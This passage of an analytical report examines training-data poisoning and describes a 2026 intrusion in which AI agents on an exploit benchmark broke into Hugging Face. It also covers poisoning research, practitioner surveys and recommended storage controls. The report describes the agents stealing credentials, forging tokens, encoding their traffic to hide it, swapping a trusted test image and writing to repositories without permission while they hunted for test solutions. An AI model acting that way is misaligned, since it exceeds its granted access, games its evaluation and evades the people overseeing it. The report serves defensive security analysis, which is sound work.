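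noze counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44% of the total. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). But agents can try thousands of routes quickly, and the failures made the successful route harder for defenders to see.

Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion, which happened on a weekend. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that an AI system connected the signals but did not rate them as critical, so it did not alert the staff on call. This delayed the defenders while the agents were moving between clusters.

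OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

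### What the agents read and changed

The agents reached many of Hugging Face's systems but little of its customers' content. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. Their names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark.

| System | What the agents read | Write permission they obtained | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
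| Users' accounts and datasets | Five customer datasets | The rights of 14 leaked user tokens | Created repositories for commands and stolen data, and reused a public dataset repository to hold private data |
| Processing workers | Credentials, source code and a small part of memory | Control of 41 workers | Installed a program that fetched and ran further commands |
| Dataset server's database | Records of searches | Unclear, although they took production database credentials | Nothing that Hugging Face found |
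| Clusters | Stored secrets, including one with 136 keys | Administrator rights | Created new containers, at least one with access to its host machine's files |
| Source code | Four private repositories, which they downloaded | Permission to edit code and propose changes | Edited one private repository in a draft that Hugging Face never merged |

The users' accounts matter most for training data. The agents wrote to a dataset hosting site without permission. An agent reused the public repository and also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not identify the owners of these public repositories or say whether the repositories already contained anyone else's records. The agents may have written only to their own repositories. If so, they exposed private data but did not damage anyone's training data.

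OpenAI's investigation also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project had used exposed tokens to create repositories on Hugging Face. Its records of this activity include a file added to a repository associated with a particular user's account. OpenAI does not say what the file contained and has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

### How strong is the finding of no tampering?

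Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the later technical investigation both reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. Four kinds of record support this conclusion, but some are more useful than others for detecting a change to training data.

The most detailed evidence comes from the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from the outside server that the agents used as their base, then matched them to its own records of what the workers and the site's API had done. It also had help that defenders rarely get from the party responsible for an intrusion. OpenAI could examine the agents' written reasoning, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

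Even so, Hugging Face could examine only the actions it recovered, and the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found once it had reconstructed the agents' encoding key. Hugging Face deciphered most of the agents' hidden commands but not all of them, so the undeciphered commands could include an edit to a dataset.

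Network flow logs record which machines exchanged data and how much. They showed no bulk copying from the dataset server's database, but they would be a poor way to detect poisoning, which can take very little data. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues would come to about two megabytes of text, far less than the benchmark file that the agents downloaded.

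Hugging Face also found no writes to the database from the machines it examined. The customer records that the agents read there were about searches, so this finding does not show that the datasets were unchanged.

Hashes give the firmest evidence of whether a file was altered, because a file's hash changes if any part of the file does. Hugging Face compared the hashes of its published software packages and container images with the expected values, and they matched. noze's summary mentions this check only for software. The same check on datasets would have been much better evidence than a search of the logs.

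Another reason to believe the finding is that the agents were apparently looking for test solutions, and changing a stranger's dataset would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's investigation, said the agents had only simulated all their destructive requests to the cloud. But they were willing to alter stored files when it helped with the task. On OpenAI's own servers, they replaced a trusted software image for the test with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other process ran the replacement.

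Widespread tampering therefore looks very unlikely. A small edit through one of the 14 leaked tokens is harder to rule out, because the site would record it as the owner's own change. An agent could also have altered a dataset while a worker was converting it, leaving the owner's original upload unchanged. Nothing in either company's findings suggests this happened.

### How the public account changed

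When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible or which model the agents were using. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the models as its own. Hugging Face had initially described both flaws in its workers as ways to run code, but its technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), distinguished the flaw that disclosed files from the one that ran code.

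Hugging Face then corrected the timeline. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* preserves an early version of the summary, in which Hugging Face said that the five datasets contained "challenge solutions". In the corrected version, the company still lists five datasets but says only that their names and files suggest a connection to the benchmarks. It also clarified its wording on how long the intrusion lasted, which had not clearly distinguished the whole campaign from the time the agents spent inside its systems.

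On 29 July, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had not broken into Modal, the cloud company whose service hosted their base. They had exploited a program that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet. The next day, Hugging Face added that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, added the count of 41 workers and the four downloaded code repositories. noze had summarised Hugging Face's July timeline as finding no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI reported that an agent had modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal. Somebody later closed the proposal and deleted its branch. According to both accounts, no unauthorised change reached a released product.

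### Which repairs would have blocked the agents?

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its workers and reduced what an intruder could do from a worker. The table combines the repairs ZenML lists with the public code changes dyb describes in *everyone took the wrong lesson from the hugging face breach*.

| Step in the intrusion | Repair | Would it have blocked the step? |
|---|---|---|
| A worker returned its own files | Stricter limits on the kinds of address a dataset can refer to | Probably, if the limits also cover local files |
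| A worker ran code from a dataset's configuration | Workers no longer evaluate expressions in configurations | Yes |
| Agents borrowed the identity of a worker's host machine | Workers can no longer reach the metadata service | Yes, by this route |
| A worker's service account gave access to other secrets | Untrusted workers no longer receive a service account token automatically | Yes, unless the agents found another credential on the worker |
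| One credential opened several clusters | Each cluster has its own credential | No for the first cluster, yes for the others |
| Agents used stolen keys from outside | New keys, fewer permanent passwords, and alerts when a token appears in an unexpected place | Partly, because an alert still needs a response |
| Staff on call received no alert | Serious signals now alert a responder within minutes | No, but it would have shortened the intrusion |

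Fixing the code-execution flaw alone would not have stopped the agents from getting Hugging Face's production credentials, which they posted to their message board at 05:04 on 11 July, 11 hours before they first ran code on a worker. A worker that stores powerful credentials is dangerous even if an intruder can only read its files.

Limiting the workers' permissions would also reduce the damage from undiscovered flaws, but it would not protect data that a worker was already allowed to change.

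Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised clusters and replaced credentials, even in clusters the agents had not accessed. These repairs removed programs and keys that an intruder could have used to return, although they would not have prevented the original intrusion. Replacing the signing key was especially important, because anyone with the old key could have kept forging tokens after Hugging Face cancelled the stolen ones.

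The repairs to the workers would not stop an outsider from using a token a user had leaked. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A company that keeps support conversations in a private Hugging Face repository would also need to check the repository's changes against its own records.

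## Has anyone poisoned a model this way, and how likely is it?

As of early December 2026, no intruder has been publicly confirmed to have altered stored training data that a model then learned from. Outsiders have often gained enough access to try, and experiments have shown that altered records can change a model's behaviour.

A claim that somebody "poisoned" a model can refer to very different events, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades.

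| Grade | What the evidence must show | Best public example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An outsider could have written to the store | Microsoft's storage link, which let anyone overwrite files for almost three years |
| Access | An outsider held working write permission | The 14 user tokens that OpenAI's agents found before they entered Hugging Face |
| Alteration | An outsider changed records meant for training | No confirmed case |
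| Effect on a model | A model learned from the changed records and behaved differently | No confirmed case through an intrusion |

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to altering training data, because the agents wrote to repositories on the site without permission. Neither company reports that the agents changed records later used for training.

### What the incident record contains

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and describes four real-world cases. None involved breaking into a data store, and two were research. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in image datasets, or edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy so that the edit stayed in the copy after moderators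 had undone it. The other research case was a 2018 study of a model that helps doctors use warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

The remaining two cases were real campaigns, but they relied on indirect influence. In March 2016, Twitter users sent offensive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within 16 hours it was posting racist statements, and Microsoft shut it down. The users only had to talk to Tay to affect it. The Russian-linked Pravda network places manipulated material on the open web and in Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it.

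Researchers have disagreed about whether poisoning happens, partly because they define it differently. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) reported that several sources confirm attackers already use it, but *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) reported that there had been no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models. Both statements can be true, because the attack on Tay was poisoning without a backdoor.

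Some claims are too vague to grade. Hershkovitz mentions several recent poisoning incidents that investigators traced to state-aligned companies and contractors, but does not name them, and mostly cites academic papers on possible attacks. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes a covert industry that injects false data and backdoors into large models. The monitor counts this as an incident, but an AI system wrote both the summary and the reasons for that label. The summary does not identify a data store, intruder or model, and the poisoning it describes could have been done through either misleading web pages or a break-in.

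Incident databases are also poorly suited to finding this kind of attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Unlike a chatbot's offensive answers, a changed record in a private bucket is invisible to them, so such a case would reach the database only if the owner noticed it and told somebody.

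The closest to a complete case is an anonymous survey reply quoted in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). A practitioner reported that their company used a partner's employees to label training data, and that the employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, "harming the models". If the account is accurate, people damaged models by deliberately altering training data, but they were authorised to write the labels, so there was no intrusion.

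### Why Apruzzese and colleagues called it unrealistic

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that attackers would rarely get reliable access to the training data of programs that learn from network traffic to recognise attacks. They assumed an attacker who already controlled a machine inside a company and wanted to stay there unnoticed.

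If the company trains its own detector, the attacker has to find the machine that holds the training data. That machine normally has strict access rules or is in a separate part of the network that the infected machine cannot reach. If the company buys its detector, the vendor holds the data, so the attacker would have to break into the vendor as well. Sending misleading traffic to a detector that regularly retrains on fresh traffic seems easier, but the attacker can only hope that the traffic ends up in the dataset, and cannot check without read access. The researchers concluded that reliable read or write access was "not very realistic".

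Much of this reasoning depends on the detector being one of the most protected parts of a company's network, with training data that few people or programs need. By contrast, the appliance company's conversations pass through four data stores, and seven identities can write to at least one of them. Machine learning clusters also tend to connect all their machines, so an intruder on one worker machine may not have to cross into a separate network to reach the others.

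Apruzzese and colleagues warned that a break-in at a vendor could let an attacker target every customer, but they thought one unlikely. That argument became weaker in 2026, when intruders reached both Mercor, a major data supplier, and Hugging Face. Uncertainty about what enters the dataset also matters little to an intruder who can edit the final snapshot.

Of their points, the one about motives applies best to other systems. They argued that a rational attacker who had taken control of the detector could achieve every goal more directly than by subtly attacking its machine learning.

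### Quicker ways to profit from a break-in

An intruder in the appliance company's bucket could copy the conversations and demand money for them the next day. To profit from a refund backdoor, the intruder would have to wait up to a month for the next training run and hope the backdoor worked. They would then have to claim refunds one at a time, each paid to an account that police might trace. If an employee checked large refunds by hand, the scheme would fail.

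*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI security has a large academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation. It cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, two practitioners described poisoning and two described stolen computing resources. One of the latter two had been "hit by crypto-miners pretty hard".

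However, stolen credentials can also give an intruder access to a data store, and adding false conversations to a file takes little skill. Attackers' preference for easy methods is therefore a stronger reason to doubt elaborate poisoning than to doubt simple changes by an intruder who already has write access.

Attackers can also make some models fail without changing the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that adding a pattern to an image can often fool an unmodified model, so a backdoor with an equally large trigger is pointless. Backdoors are still useful when the trigger has to be small, because a single pixel can be enough, whereas a pattern that works on many images without a backdoor may have to change 2 to 10% of the input. Attackers can similarly manipulate an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document it will read.

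### Why change the data instead of the model?

An intruder who can edit training data may also be able to edit the files that store the finished model's weights, or parameters. An edited file takes effect as soon as the company loads it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that changing the dataset gives only indirect and usually weaker control over the model.

An intruder could also tamper with the computer that runs the model, without changing the weights file. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report on this by the security firm Eclypsium. The host machine's operating system and graphics drivers are the easiest targets, but an intruder could also attack its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In one of Eclypsium's examples, a small change while the model is running makes it more likely to choose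 an unsafe software component when it writes code.

Changing the application's own code may be even simpler. At the appliance company, an intruder could make the chat application approve a refund whenever a customer typed an odd phrase, without training anything. Real attackers use code in this way. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, researchers found malware in May 2026 in the model repository then at the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

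But many of the people who could change training data have only limited access to a company's systems. A leaked upload link may give access only to a bucket of raw files, and the labelling contractor's account gives access only to the dataset site. Neither would let an outsider change the weights or the chat application.

Altered data can also be harder to detect and remove than altered weights. A company can record the hash of its weights when training ends and check it before each use, which would reveal a replaced file. If an intruder changes the data before training, the company records the hash of a model that is already faulty, so the check passes. The company can fix tampered weights by restoring the original file, but false conversations left in the ticket database can also enter next month's model.

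### Who would have a reason to do it?

Hershkovitz argues that states, competitors, insiders and criminals all have motives for poisoning. A state might want to weaken a rival's trust in AI-assisted intelligence, and could work patiently through contractors to hide its role. A company might bias a competitor's model so that customers lose confidence in it. Criminals could poison a bank's fraud-detection model so that it missed their own transactions. This would make money faster than the refund scheme, because each missed transaction could be worth a lot.

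States damage computer systems without expecting to profit. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of destructive malware attacks, which Hershkovitz links to the NotPetya operation. But that example also supports the sceptics, because a state that wants to cause damage can destroy data instead of poisoning it. Poisoning makes more sense when the aim is to mislead a rival who still trusts the system.

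Poisoning also has the advantage of outlasting the intrusion, because cancelling a stolen key does not restore the changed records. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker could plant a backdoor years before a crisis and leave it dormant until then. This plan would be fragile, because the poisoned model or records would have to remain in use until the crisis.

Hershkovitz's argument depends largely on how little access poisoning requires. An attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where developers will collect it. A state that can do this has less reason to risk a break-in, although it would still need to break in to reach private post-training data or delete other people's records.

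Arguments about incentives also depend on the attackers being human. The agents that entered Hugging Face, in an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot", were looking for test solutions and had no use for money. An agent whose task depended on how another model behaved might have a reason no criminal would share to change that model's training data. There is no known example of this, but the record of human crime is little help in predicting how rare it will be.

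At most companies, a break-in is much more likely to lead to theft, extortion or cryptocurrency mining than to poisoned data. Poisoning is more plausible where an outsider can profit from a model's mistakes, as in fraud detection, or where a government relies on the model for decisions that a rival wants to distort. Nobody has good enough data to estimate a percentage for either case.

### What practitioners have reported

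Companies were worried about poisoning before they had much experience of it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) spoke to 28 organisations, and ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. The researchers thought Tay's fame might be one reason. Only six of the organisations, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic".

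Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners two years later. They found that 17.3% had seen somebody circumvent one of their AI systems, but many of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary data breaches. Only two descriptions were of poisoning. One was of the sabotage by labellers, and the other gave little detail beyond the claim that somebody had retrained models to give false outputs. About half of the practitioners thought an attack was unlikely or very unlikely in the next twelve months. Those who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not reach the data (14 replies). Some doubted that anyone would be motivated to try (8 replies).

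In a larger survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their systems. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to the training data and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Most of the rest gave no clear answer or described access within the company.

These answers cover only the access that practitioners know about. The appliance company's data team would have said that outsiders couldn't access its data, even though a public guide contained a link granting full control. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be higher than their figures suggest. They also found that academic papers assumed attackers had more access than is realistic, because most of the poisoning studies they considered assumed control of 10 to 30% of the training data.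 Later experiments have weakened that objection by showing that a few hundred records can be enough for a simple backdoor.

A commercial poll gives a far higher figure. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and the UK said their organisations had suffered data poisoning. The research company Censuswide ran the poll for ISMS.online, which sells compliance software and benefits from concern about such attacks.

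That would be about 780 victims, compared with two poisoning reports among 139 practitioners in 2022. Attacks may have become more common, but different definitions more likely explain much of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* defines poisoning as occurring when attackers "seek to interfere" with training data, so a failed attempt or a batch of fake product reviews could count. The poll also records what managers believe, without investigating each case. Vectra AI says none of the analyst or survey sources it checked contained an incidence figure, so it either missed this poll or did not accept the result.

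None of these surveys measures how often intruders change stored data. To do that, a survey would have to count break-ins separately from indirect influence on the data, and ask respondents how they knew that records had changed.

### How much does the lack of known cases prove?

A case becomes public only if the company keeps enough records to notice the change, compares them, connects the difference to an intruder and tells somebody outside. If each step happened a third of the time, about 1% of cases would become public.

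If each case independently has the same chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none of *n* cases is publicly known is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of cases at which this chance falls to about 5%. If there had been more cases than that, at least one would very likely be public.

| Chance that a case becomes public | Number of cases that could plausibly stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
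| 10% | About 28 |
| 50% | About 4 |

Nobody has measured *p*, but there are reasons to think it is low. A poisoner gains nothing by telling the victim, unlike an extortion gang, which announces its crime to get paid. Hershkovitz also reports that the best detection tools do little better than chance at realistic amounts of poisoned data, although the study cited covered only AI systems that write code.

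Practitioners do not seem to know how well they would detect an attack either. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate their chance of noticing one from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and varied so widely that the researchers could not use them. Companies struggle to detect even attacks aimed at their staff. *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* (Alsop, 2026) reports a poll by the professional association ISACA in which 35% of European organisations could not say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack.

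The definition of an incident can also keep cases out of the record. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm. If the appliance company found false conversations in its snapshot and removed them before training, the discovery would be valuable evidence that the data had been altered but would count only as a near miss.

Evidence is also lost when old logs are deleted. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise built up in small steps. Storage access logs are separate records, but they too can be deleted before anyone notices a compromise. Microsoft's link was public for 35 months, so six months of logs would have covered about a sixth of that time.

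The lack of known cases would be much stronger evidence that this kind of poisoning is rare if companies routinely checked their training data after break-ins. To do so, each company would need a log of individual writes, the exact snapshot used to train each model, and an older copy that the intruder could not have reached. If 100 companies typical of breached organisations compared every record an intruder could have changed and found no alterations, the true rate of tampering among breached organisations would probably be below 3%. Companies would also have to publish negative results, which they currently have little reason to do.

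## Which controls prevent an unauthorised write?

The appliance company can protect its curated snapshot by letting fewer identities write to it and by making those identities harder to take over. The table applies seven controls in order, starting from the five identities that can currently change the snapshot.

| Control | Route it closes | Who can write to the snapshot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
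| None yet | None | Data engineer, workers' account, administrator, training job, backup service |
| Separate reader and writer identities | Taking over a program that never needed to write | Data engineer, workers' account, administrator |
| Short-lived credentials | Finding an old key or link | The same three |
| Network segmentation | Lateral movement from an office computer | The same three |
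| Isolated workers | Crafted data files | Data engineer, publishing service, administrator |
| Prompt patching | Flaws that already have a fix | The same three |
| A second person's approval | Taking over one employee's account | Publishing service |
| Storage that refuses overwriting | Editing a finished snapshot | Publishing service, which can only add new snapshots |

### Fewer writers and shorter-lived keys

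The training job can write to the bucket only because of an old default setting, so the company gives it a new identity that can only read the snapshot. The backup service is harder to restrict because it has to restore damaged files. The company lets it read the snapshot but has it restore files to a separate bucket, where staff can check the recovered copy before anyone trains on it.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has outlined its planned security controls for AI. Organisations would consider giving each training pipeline its own unique identity, and would limit service accounts to specific datasets. OWASP points out that some application engineers need to work with real training data but don't need to change it.

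Researchers lose some convenience, because a model engineer who notices a wrong label during training can no longer correct it in the snapshot and has to send the correction to the data team. NIST also expects people and programs to need different access over a model's life, so somebody has to keep reviewing the permissions.

Separate identities don't help if an outsider takes over one of the three remaining writers. Separate identities also depend on the storage software enforcing each identity's limits, which MinIO failed to do until October 2025.

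The company next replaces its permanent keys with credentials that expire after an hour. A program proves its identity to a central service, receives a temporary credential and requests another when that one expires. This makes old leaks nearly harmless. The years-old keys that Truffle Security found still working in public code would have expired before most people could find them.

Short expiry makes long jobs less reliable, because an overnight conversion has to renew its credential several times and may stop halfway if a renewal fails. It also makes signed links impractical for publishing data. The engineer's link for the university would expire before most readers saw it, so the company would do better to put the sample conversations in a separate public bucket.

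An intruder who is still on a machine can request a new credential just as the program does. The agents that entered Hugging Face did this and also forged identity tokens with a stolen signing key. The company therefore has to protect the service that issues credentials at least as carefully as the bucket.

### Barriers around the processing workers

The company now divides its network so that office computers cannot connect to the processing cluster. The shared machine could not reach a worker, so the key in the analyst's folder would not be enough to log in to one. The company also sets the bucket to refuse requests from outside the company's network, because a stolen key would otherwise work from anywhere.

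OWASP suggests separate areas for external data, application development, data engineering, training, and data collected while a model is in use. Keeping training separate also lets the company test data for poisoning as it arrives from the less protected areas.

Researchers spend more time waiting for approval and copying data. An analyst who wants to try an idea on last month's conversations must request a copy of them or work on a machine inside the data area, where installing a new software library may need permission.

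Network segmentation does little to stop an intruder who is already inside a segment. An intruder on one Ray worker can still reach the other workers, and SAP's shared disks had no further protection once Wiz's researchers got past the network barrier.

The workers are still a weak point because they open files that strangers wrote. The company therefore splits their work in two. Isolated workers open the incoming files, each processing a single batch in a fresh container that the company deletes afterwards. These workers have no internet access and can only add their results to a staging area. A small publishing service then copies the finished records from the staging area to the snapshot bucket. It accepts only plain text in one fixed format, which gives an attacker far fewer ways to exploit it with a crafted file. The publishing service replaces the workers' account as a writer, so the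 total stays at three.

A malicious Parquet file could still take over an isolated worker, but the intruder would find no other credentials there and could change only the records in that batch. Those changes may be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

Starting a new container for every batch slows conversion, which is already the slowest part of many training pipelines. A short delay matters little for a nightly job, but it could leave expensive graphics processors idle when workers convert data during training. Researchers may also have to give up unusual file formats that the company cannot open safely.

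Isolation gives the company some time to install updates, but does not remove the need for them. OWASP recommends an inventory of every library in use, including those that other libraries bring in, and deadlines for fixing flaws based on their severity. It cautions that a list of components does not block anything until an organisation builds a check that uses it. If the company cannot install a fix at once, it can restrict or switch off the affected tool, narrow the tool's network access or monitor it more closely. NIST's outline proposes scanning for flaws when a system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

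Updates can interrupt running jobs. A new version of a library may also process text slightly differently, so researchers can no longer strictly compare results from before and after the update. A team in the middle of a long experiment has a good reason to delay updating, but attackers can still exploit the flaw until the team installs the fix.

Even immediate patching cannot close a flaw that has no fix, and Google Cloud's estimate suggests that attackers often strike before a patch exists.

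### A second person and a lock

The data engineer and the administrator are now the only people who can change the snapshot. The company removes the engineer's write access and has them submit corrections to the staging area instead. A colleague reviews each change, and the publishing service copies it only after approval. OWASP similarly recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to the data and settings that shape an AI agent after its initial training.

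The company also removes the administrator's write access to the bucket. An administrator could normally restore it by editing the permissions, so the company requires a second administrator to approve those edits. The publishing service is then the only identity that can write to the snapshot.

Approval slows even obvious corrections, and the reviewer has to know the data well enough to judge them. In an emergency at night, the company has to reach two administrators before anyone can repair the bucket's permissions.

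Review works well for small corrections, where the reviewer can read every changed record, but much less well for a whole month's data. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 conversations, including 250 false ones added by an intruder. A reviewer who reads *n* conversations at random has about a (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ chance of missing all 250. Someone who reads 200 has only a 39% chance of seeing a false one, and would need to read about 1,200 for a 95% chance. The reviewer would also have to recognise the conversation as false, which is difficult if the intruder changed only its label.

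The company's last control is to lock each finished snapshot for 90 days so that nobody can overwrite or delete it. An intruder could then no longer alter a snapshot just before training and restore the original afterwards.

The protection depends on how the storage service implements the lock. Some services accept a new file with the same name and keep the locked file as an older version. A training job that loads the file by name would then read the intruder's copy, so the job has to specify the version that the company approved. Certain administrators can also remove some locks early, so these locks prevent accidents but are weaker against someone who has taken over an administrator's account.

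The NSA guidance recommends a related design, a signed database to which users can only add entries. If somebody permanently edits a record, the database keeps the edited version as a new entry. The guidance recommends this only "where feasible", because organisations may need to delete old material.

Deletion is also the main difficulty with locked snapshots. If a customer asks the company to erase a conversation, the company may have to wait up to three months to remove it from every copy. It also has to pay to store three or four locked snapshots at a time. Researchers who find an error cannot repair the old snapshot, so they have to publish a corrected one and make sure everyone uses it. A lock preserves any false records already in the data.

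### What the last writer could still do

An outsider who took over the publishing service could not alter the locked snapshots but could choose what went into the next one. The service is supposed to copy only approved records, but the outsider could make it ignore the approvals. They could add 250 false conversations after the review, or leave out every complaint about a leaking dishwasher. The storage log would show the usual identity writing at the usual time. The company could catch the change by comparing hashes of the snapshot and the approved batch, as long as a different identity made the comparison.

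The outsider would not need the publishing service's credential if they could change its code. The company should therefore count everyone who can edit that code as a possible writer, and require a second person to approve code changes too. OWASP warns that malicious software components can gain access to training data when developers run them in the same environment as the data. An update like the one TeamPCP planted in the LiteLLM library could affect the publishing service if the service used that library.

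Two administrators acting together, or an outsider who controlled both of their accounts, could also give a new identity write access. A flaw in the cloud provider's systems might bypass all seven controls.

The seven controls protect the snapshot from direct edits, but false records can still enter it through the company's normal process. Most outsiders would probably find it easier to change the data before it reached the publishing service. The chat application can still write to the ticket database, and the contractor can set labels on the dataset site. Dishonest customers can submit false ratings without any write access.

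### What the 2025 joint guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies lists ten practices. Its most detailed advice covers how to establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Organisations should choose reliable sources, record the data's path through their systems, and verify it with hashes and digital signatures. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. The guidance also recommends access controls based on the sensitivity of the data, trusted computing systems, encryption, certified storage devices, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

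A company that buys data should check it before storing it. The NSA and its partners say buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems contain no data known to be compromised. This requirement could encourage suppliers to look for tampering, but a supplier that has not noticed an intrusion could still honestly certify compromised data.

The guidance barely covers stolen keys, software updates, files that attack the worker that opens them, or approval by a second person. These are serious gaps for training data. The agents that entered Hugging Face a year later used both leaked tokens and a crafted dataset. Checking incoming data for false or malicious records does not prevent an attack through a crafted dataset, because a worker usually has to open a file to check it. The guidance also recommends processing data in secure enclaves, which keep outsiders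 from interfering with a computation but don't make a malicious file safe to open inside them.

The gaps are partly a matter of scope. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that data security depends on basic cybersecurity, but refer readers to a general US catalogue of controls for the details. A data team that followed only the ten practices could sign its datasets and still have a permanent key that an intruder could steal.

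Most of the advice in AWS's *Protect against data poisoning threats* is about noticing a change and undoing it. AWS rates the risk of ignoring this guidance as high. It advises customers to record who changed the data and when, watch for unexpected shifts, compare each new model with the previous one, and keep old versions of both data and models. AWS explains access rights for its storage in separate documents, so a customer who read only this page would miss much of what prevents an unauthorised write.

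| Control | NSA guidance | OWASP | AWS page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate readers and writers | Access controls, with little detail | Least privilege and restricted areas for data | Not covered |
| Short-lived credentials | Not covered | A secret manager for credentials used by tools and outside services | Not covered |
| Network segmentation | Mentions "Zero Trust", a design that trusts no machine because of its location | Separate areas, with tighter segmentation while a fix is pending | Not covered |
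| Isolated workers | Secure enclaves | Isolated environments for testing supplied models | Checks on inputs |
| Prompt patching | Refers readers to general security controls | Inventory, warnings and repair deadlines | Regular scans of software libraries |
| Second person's approval | The person making a change signs it | Separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes | A record of who made each change |
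| No overwriting | An add-only signed database | Storage that identifies each file by its contents | Old versions for recovery |

OWASP gives the most help with preventing unauthorised writes, but its advice on separate roles appears in a passage about AI agents, so a company that trains an ordinary classifier might not think to apply it.

The NSA guidance and the AWS page both recommend encryption, which protects data from someone who copies a disk or intercepts a transfer. It does not stop an intruder who has taken over an identity that can use the encryption key. For example, the publishing service must be able to write encrypted files, so an intruder who controlled it could write them too.

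The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, a measure OWASP lists too. This may help against targeted errors, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that it does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, so it is a poor substitute for controlling who can write to the training data.

### Who has to follow these rules?

None of this advice is compulsory in itself. The NSA and its partners present their recommendations as best practices, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

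The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, the technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves developers considerable freedom to choose controls.

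This duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or law enforcement. For systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. *Article 15*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the law, shows the same dates. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

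A chatbot that answers questions about dishwashers probably falls outside the high-risk categories. If the appliance company built a model to screen job applicants, Article 15 would apply to that model from December 2027.

The amendment did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines, sets further requirements for general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. These duties fall mainly on large AI developers. They might protect the appliance company indirectly if it built its chatbot on one of those developers' models, but they would not protect its own snapshot.

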